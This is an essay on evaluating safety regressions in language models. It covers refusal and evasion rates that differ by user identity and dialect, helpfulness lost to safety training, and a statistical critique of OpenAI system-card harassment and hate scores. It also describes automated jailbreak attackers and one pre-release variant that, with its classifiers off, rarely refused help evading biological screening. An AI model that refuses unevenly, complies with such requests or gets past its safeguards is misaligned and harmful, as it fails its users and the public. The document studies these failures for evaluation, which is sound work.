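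The evidence on dialect is more mixed than it was in 2021. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Gemma 3 to complete sentences from Wikipedia. The model was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be a Black man than when he claimed to be White. The paper also reports that writing the instruction in dialect nearly eliminates refusals, like a "jailbreak".

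The raw counts support a narrower conclusion, that stating an identity apparently caused most of the evasions. Out of about 2,200 prompts per condition, Gemma evaded 630 from the self-described Black user, compared with 95 when the instruction was in standard English and the user stated no identity. It evaded 116 with an instruction in African-American English and 16 with one in Singaporean English, so only Singaporean English reduced evasions below the level for standard English. Of the 1,743 refusals, only 38 were outright, and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. The sentences themselves were in standard English, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model understands a dialect, which Xu and colleagues did test.

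Safety training may even reduce some differences in style. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version without safeguards on questions in African-American English. Without the safeguards, accuracy was about 1% lower and the explanations were simpler, which the paper interprets as a stronger adjustment to the user's dialect. Confirming this would require testing both versions on the same questions in standard English.

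A model can also become less useful without refusing anything. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four large chat models with copies from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. They asked both versions harmless but risky-sounding questions in six languages, and another model judged which version's answer was more helpful. In three of the four model families, safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. On two of the three question sets, refusal rates explained little of this gap. When both versions answered, the preferred answer was usually chosen for its practical detail or breadth.

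The fourth model, Qwen3, lost the most helpfulness in English. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training that hardly took effect in the other languages, where the model was also less well protected. A small loss of helpfulness can therefore mean that the safeguards aren't working.

### What to measure alongside toxicity

Scoring refusals for bias doesn't show which group a model refuses more often. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) compared answers about Americans and North Koreans. In one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B refused 20 of 60 prompts about Americans and 43 of 60 about North Koreans. A toxicity classifier flagged none of the refusals. When scored with a list of biased words, the answers about North Koreans rated 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans without the refusals, and 1.95 times with them. Including the refusals therefore made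 the group that Llama refused more often look better treated. Another word list flagged every refusal, but only because its software split "can't" in two and the list contained "can".

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates separately for each group, with a third category for answers that open with a disclaimer. Refusals are also easy to miscount. In their other set of questions, a search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed 20 refusals with a curly one, so the ratio between the two groups came out as 1.15 instead of 1.76.

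The harmless requests also have to be difficult enough to reveal a change. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models nearly saturated the classic over-refusal tests, so a re-test needs newer prompts or real requests from users. A tester should run the following measures on both the old and new models, together with the toxicity prompts:

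| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Repetition, length and empty outputs | Fluent nonsense, or an answer to a different question |
| Loss on harmless text, by topic, group and dialect | Safeguards outside the weights, and text the model can predict but the system rarely returns |
| Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Damage limited to sensitive subjects, which ordinary tasks seldom raise |
| Refusals of harmless requests, by group and language | Vague or thin answers, and refusals in unexpected wording |
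| Side-by-side ratings of helpfulness | Unequal treatment that shows up only across many answers, and padding if the judge favours long answers |

Each group, like each category of toxicity, needs enough prompts to tell a real change from chance. The developer should also decide before the run how large a loss on each measure would block the release, since excusing a loss is tempting after seeing a much lower toxicity score.

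## What developers report from one release to the next

People outside a company can rarely run these checks on its old models, so they depend on system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5 and its successors report scores for harassment and hate on a set of conversations called the Production Benchmarks. These scores form a public series of re-tests, although the test changed during the series.

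### A test built from earlier failures

OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because its earlier tests had become "relatively saturated", meaning that its models were close to the top score. Such a test can't separate a good model from a better one. If an old model fails on 0.2% of prompts and a new one on 0.1%, a test of 1,000 prompts would be expected to show two failures against one, a gap that chance often produces. Prompts hard enough to raise both rates a hundredfold would produce about 200 failures against 100, a gap that chance alone is unlikely to explain.

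According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the new test set represents difficult examples from real use and was built around cases that existing models didn't handle well. The conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns include bad replies from past models. The model under test therefore has to break a pattern of bad replies, which is harder than avoiding them in a fresh conversation.

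The main measure, not_unsafe, is the share of model replies that automated graders judge to be within OpenAI's policy for the category being tested. A harassment score of 0.836 means that 16.4% of replies broke the harassment policy. Refusals and off-topic answers count as passes. Because the graders apply OpenAI's policy rather than a general definition of toxicity, a reply full of insults also passes if the policy permits it in that context.

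These are the scores for the fast "instant" versions of GPT-5 and its first two successors:

| Version | Harassment | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-instant, August 2025 | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| GPT-5-instant, October 2025 | 0.745 | 0.806 |
| GPT-5.1-instant | 0.836 | 0.897 |
| GPT-5.2-instant | 0.770 | 0.802 |

The selection effect may account for part of the early rise. OpenAI doesn't say which models' failures the conversations came from, but if the August version was one of those models, it started at a disadvantage that later versions didn't have.

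### GPT-5.2 improved in one version and regressed in the other

The last row comes from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. The instant version's scores fell from 0.836 to 0.770 on harassment and from 0.897 to 0.802 on hate, back to about the level of October's GPT-5. The "thinking" version, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, rose from 0.749 to 0.859 on harassment and from 0.824 to 0.923 on hate.

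OpenAI doesn't publish the number of conversations in each test, which we need to judge whether the falls could be due to chance. The hate test probably had 273, because every rounded hate score in the November and December cards matches a whole number of passes out of 273. If so, GPT-5.1-instant failed 28 conversations and GPT-5.2-instant failed 54. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

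The harassment test must have at least 334 graded replies, because a smaller set couldn't produce two scores as close as the 0.745 and 0.747 in the November table. At that size, chance alone would produce a fall in harassment this large about 3% of the time, and less often if the set is larger. Both estimates assume that the conversations are independent.

A change in the graders is a less likely explanation. All of GPT-5.1-instant's scores are the same in both cards, so OpenAI probably reused its November results instead of retesting the model. If the graders had become stricter in between, only the new model's scores would have dropped. But GPT-5.1-thinking has new scores in December, and they changed by only 0.002 on harassment and 0.015 on hate, so most of the 0.095 drop in the hate score was probably a real regression.

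OpenAI doesn't mention it in its commentary. The December card describes both GPT-5.2 versions as generally on par with their predecessors or better. It does discuss a fall from 0.976 to 0.878 in the instant version's score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), which it attributes partly to grader errors and partly to a regression on requests about illicit activity.

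A month earlier, OpenAI had been more forthcoming about a fall of similar size. GPT-5.1-thinking scored 0.747 on harassment, down from 0.815 for GPT-5-thinking, and 0.839 on hate, down from 0.883. OpenAI called these "light regressions" and promised further work. The next thinking version scored higher on both measures. In the text of the two cards, OpenAI mentions the fall it soon reversed but not the one in GPT-5.2-instant.

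### One model with two scores

A named model's score can change from one card to the next. GPT-5.2-thinking scored 0.859 on harassment in December 2025, but only 0.810 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April:

| Harassment score | November 2025 card | December 2025 card | April 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-thinking | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.706 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | | 0.859 | 0.810 |
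| GPT-5.4-thinking | | | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.5 | | | 0.822 |

GPT-5.2-thinking's score fell by 0.049 between two cards, although the model's name stayed the same. In the April card, GPT-5.4 scores 0.020 lower than GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 scores 0.032 higher than GPT-5.4. Both differences between releases are smaller than that 0.049 drop.

Comparing scores from different cards can reverse a conclusion. Someone who compared December's 0.859 for GPT-5.2 with April's 0.822 for GPT-5.5 would report a regression of 0.037. But the April card lists both models in one table, where GPT-5.5 scores 0.012 higher.

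OpenAI warns that scores for older models come from their latest versions, which may differ from the versions at launch, so "GPT-5.2-thinking" may not have been the same model in December and April. It also warns that the evaluations are "subject to some variation", which covers chance and might also cover changes to the test.

In the table, GPT-5.1-thinking's score fell by 0.043 between the same two cards, nearly as much as GPT-5.2-thinking's, and the gap between them stayed almost constant (0.110 in December and 0.104 in April). Two separate model updates would be unlikely to produce such similar drops. A stricter grader or a harder set of conversations would lower both scores together, much as changes to Perspective moved the scores of old outputs. On hate, however, GPT-5.1-thinking's score fell by 0.016 while GPT-5.2-thinking's rose by 0.004, so a change in the grader or conversations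 may not explain the results in every category.

Comparing developers is harder still. OpenAI takes its test conversations from its own models' mistakes, and its graders apply its own policy, so the test would measure a competitor's model against the weak points of OpenAI's models. Meta also measured its 90% repair rate for Llama 2 on its own past failures. Neither figure can show whose model is less abusive. Comparing them fairly would take a shared set of prompts and a single scorer, as in AILuminate.

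### A fall caused by translations

GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate in April, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4-thinking. The share of replies scored as violating more than doubled, from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI investigated and explained in a footnote that the low score came from requests to translate text with disallowed content, and that its policy permits such translations.

The explanation is plausible. A faithful translation of a hateful sentence is itself hateful when read alone, so a grader that gives too little weight to the request will flag it. But OpenAI left the score at 0.868 and gave neither the number of translations nor a corrected figure, so readers can't tell whether a correction would bring GPT-5.5 level with GPT-5.4 or only close part of the gap.

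The footnote also doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 scored so much better in the same table. GPT-5.4 may have refused or toned down more of the translations, in which case GPT-5.5 lost points for being more useful. Or the grader may have scored similar replies differently. Having people regrade the translations from both models would show which explanation is right.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) merged harassment and hate into one test, still called "hate", to remove overlap between the two. GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.000 on it. Pooling the old conversations would have given a score between April's 0.822 and 0.868, so the conversations, the policy, the graders or the model must also have changed.

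OpenAI still lists all the models together under hate. These are their scores in the two cards:

| Hate score | April card | July card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-thinking | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.4-thinking | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.868 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 0.982 |

Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The smaller ones, Terra and Luna, both scored 1.000. The first three scores are identical in the two cards, and so are those models' scores in every other category that the July table keeps. OpenAI apparently copied these scores into the July table without running the older models on the merged test. If so, the steady rise from 0.808 to 1.000 combines results from two different tests and is not evidence of progress.

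The merged test also appears to be small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, gives results for six more versions, all at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use the models that way. GPT-5.3 Instant and the first two versions of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 1.000, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.965, and the new versions of Sol and Luna scored 0.982 and 0.965. Every result on the merged test in the two cards is 1.000, 0.982 or 0.965, which are the scores that 0, 1 or 2 failures out of 57 would produce. The three copied scores don't match any whole number of failures out of 57.

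If the test has 57 conversations, Sol beat the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant by a single reply, and OpenAI is right to report no significant difference. Even a model with a perfect score could fail on up to 5% of similar conversations. The benchmark replaced a saturated test and is now nearly saturated too, at least for hate.

By August, OpenAI was warning more explicitly that readers shouldn't directly compare a card's results with scores that appear only in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. The advice is sound, but scores copied into a new table look comparable even when they come from an older test.

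### Difficult prompts and ordinary traffic

OpenAI stresses that error rates on the Production Benchmarks don't represent average use. To estimate those, it began a second kind of test with OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March:

1. Take recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Delete the model's final reply.
3. Have the new model write that reply instead.
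4. Let an automated labeller check the new reply for violations.

For GPT-5.5, this gave an estimate that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate the harassment policy, or about 560 in a million. On the difficult conversations, GPT-5.5 broke the policy 17.8% of the time, about 300 times as often. The difficult set makes rare failures common enough to compare models, while the traffic sample estimates how often people would encounter them. Both tests leave out the filters around the model, so OpenAI expects the real rate to be lower.

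At such low rates, false alarms could account for nearly the whole estimate. Wrongly flagging just one harmless turn in 2,000 would be enough for the labeller to produce a rate of 0.05%.

Resampling has its own problems. The users in the sample were reacting to the previous model, so replacing only the final reply can't show whether the new model would have been ruder at the start and made the conversation escalate. Traffic also changes over time, and the full context of the original conversation is difficult to reconstruct. To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 rewrite its own replies and compared the violation rates with those of the originals. The rates should have matched apart from chance, but OpenAI found "sometimes significant biases" and called the method experimental.

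The harassment estimates from three successive cards show what can go wrong when a reader lines them up:

| Card | New model | Source of the conversations | Violations per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 47 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 56 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | 8.6 |

The apparent sixfold fall in harassment at the last step almost certainly came from a change of method. OpenAI had changed its procedure considerably by July, and it says the GPT-5.5 rates from the new procedure are not comparable with April's estimates. When it ran both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the new procedure, it predicted about the same overall number of violations for each. Sexual content rose by 40% and disallowed replies about mental health fell by roughly 40%, but no other category, including harassment, changed significantly.

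Running the old and new models through the same simulation is another use of the paired design, and it is the most trustworthy part of the July results. OpenAI also reported that the simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed by a factor of 1.2 across categories, with larger errors for rare violations. The sample excluded conversations with images and conversations from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

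For a category as rare as harassment, a finding of "no significant change" is weak reassurance unless the sample is very large. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time. Under that rule, it would need about 1.1 million turns from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 40% rise from 8.6 per 100,000.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

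For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI described a testing programme that comes close to addressing all three questions, about old failures, unseen prompts and new searches. The company says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it ran regression tests on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest attacker models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two of the tests in more detail. The first uses a fixed set of hostile prompts. They were written by attacker models, including GPT-Red, which OpenAI had instructed to break earlier GPT models. Half the prompts in each category came from a held-out attacker, which had produced no training data for Astra. If Astra resisted the familiar attacker but not the held-out one, its training would have taught it to recognise one attacker's style.

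The held-out half doesn't remove the selection effect. Both kinds of attacker targeted older models, so the prompts suit those models' weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are "expected" for this reason. Astra's lead on the fixed set therefore overstates how much harder it is to attack, because nobody selected the prompts for their success against Astra.

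The second test corrects for this by letting the attackers respond to Astra itself. They study its answers and change their approach over a conversation of several turns. These attackers were also held out, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from the ones used in training. For a budget of $n$ attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The score therefore depends heavily on $n$, just as toxicity probability depends on the number of outputs per prompt, and large budgets separate models that look almost identical after one attempt. If attempts are independent, a model that fails 1% of them withstands a hundred only 37% of the time, while one that fails 0.1% does so 90% of the time. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than independent attempts would.

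Large budgets also magnify the effect of the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless replies as unsafe, a perfect model would appear to fail 39% of the time at a budget of 100. In the August update, OpenAI had already warned that results vary more at high budgets because the grader, too, has to judge every attempt correctly. It described its results from a similar test as "directional rather than definitive".

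OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models in both tests, but neither measures toxicity. The fixed set covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, and the adaptive test scores whether a reply could meaningfully help someone carry out a harmful request. A toxicity test could copy their design, with hate and harassment as the categories and a scorer that recognises abuse.

There is less evidence on hate itself. OpenAI reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on the Production Benchmarks. The measure, now called the safe completion rate, covers the model's actions as well as its replies. Astra scored lower than Sol on hate in a separate test that combines text with images, but OpenAI says the drop was not statistically significant.

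The Astra card also compares safety on harmful requests with helpfulness on legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both and is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental warnings, which the not_unsafe metric alone could not have shown.

### Cards since September 2026

The October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), still has a section on difficult prompts and another on attacks over several turns. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted when the two new models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

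Outside testers saw a regression of this kind before the release, though it concerned biological misuse rather than toxicity. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that, with the external biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, unlike earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra. Variants with all the production safeguards refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the problem.

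After SecureBio reported its findings, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in the same benchmark, again with the classifiers off. Testing, repair and re-testing together took less than three weeks. Because the re-test used the benchmark that had exposed the weakness, its perfect score shows only that OpenAI fixed the reported failures.
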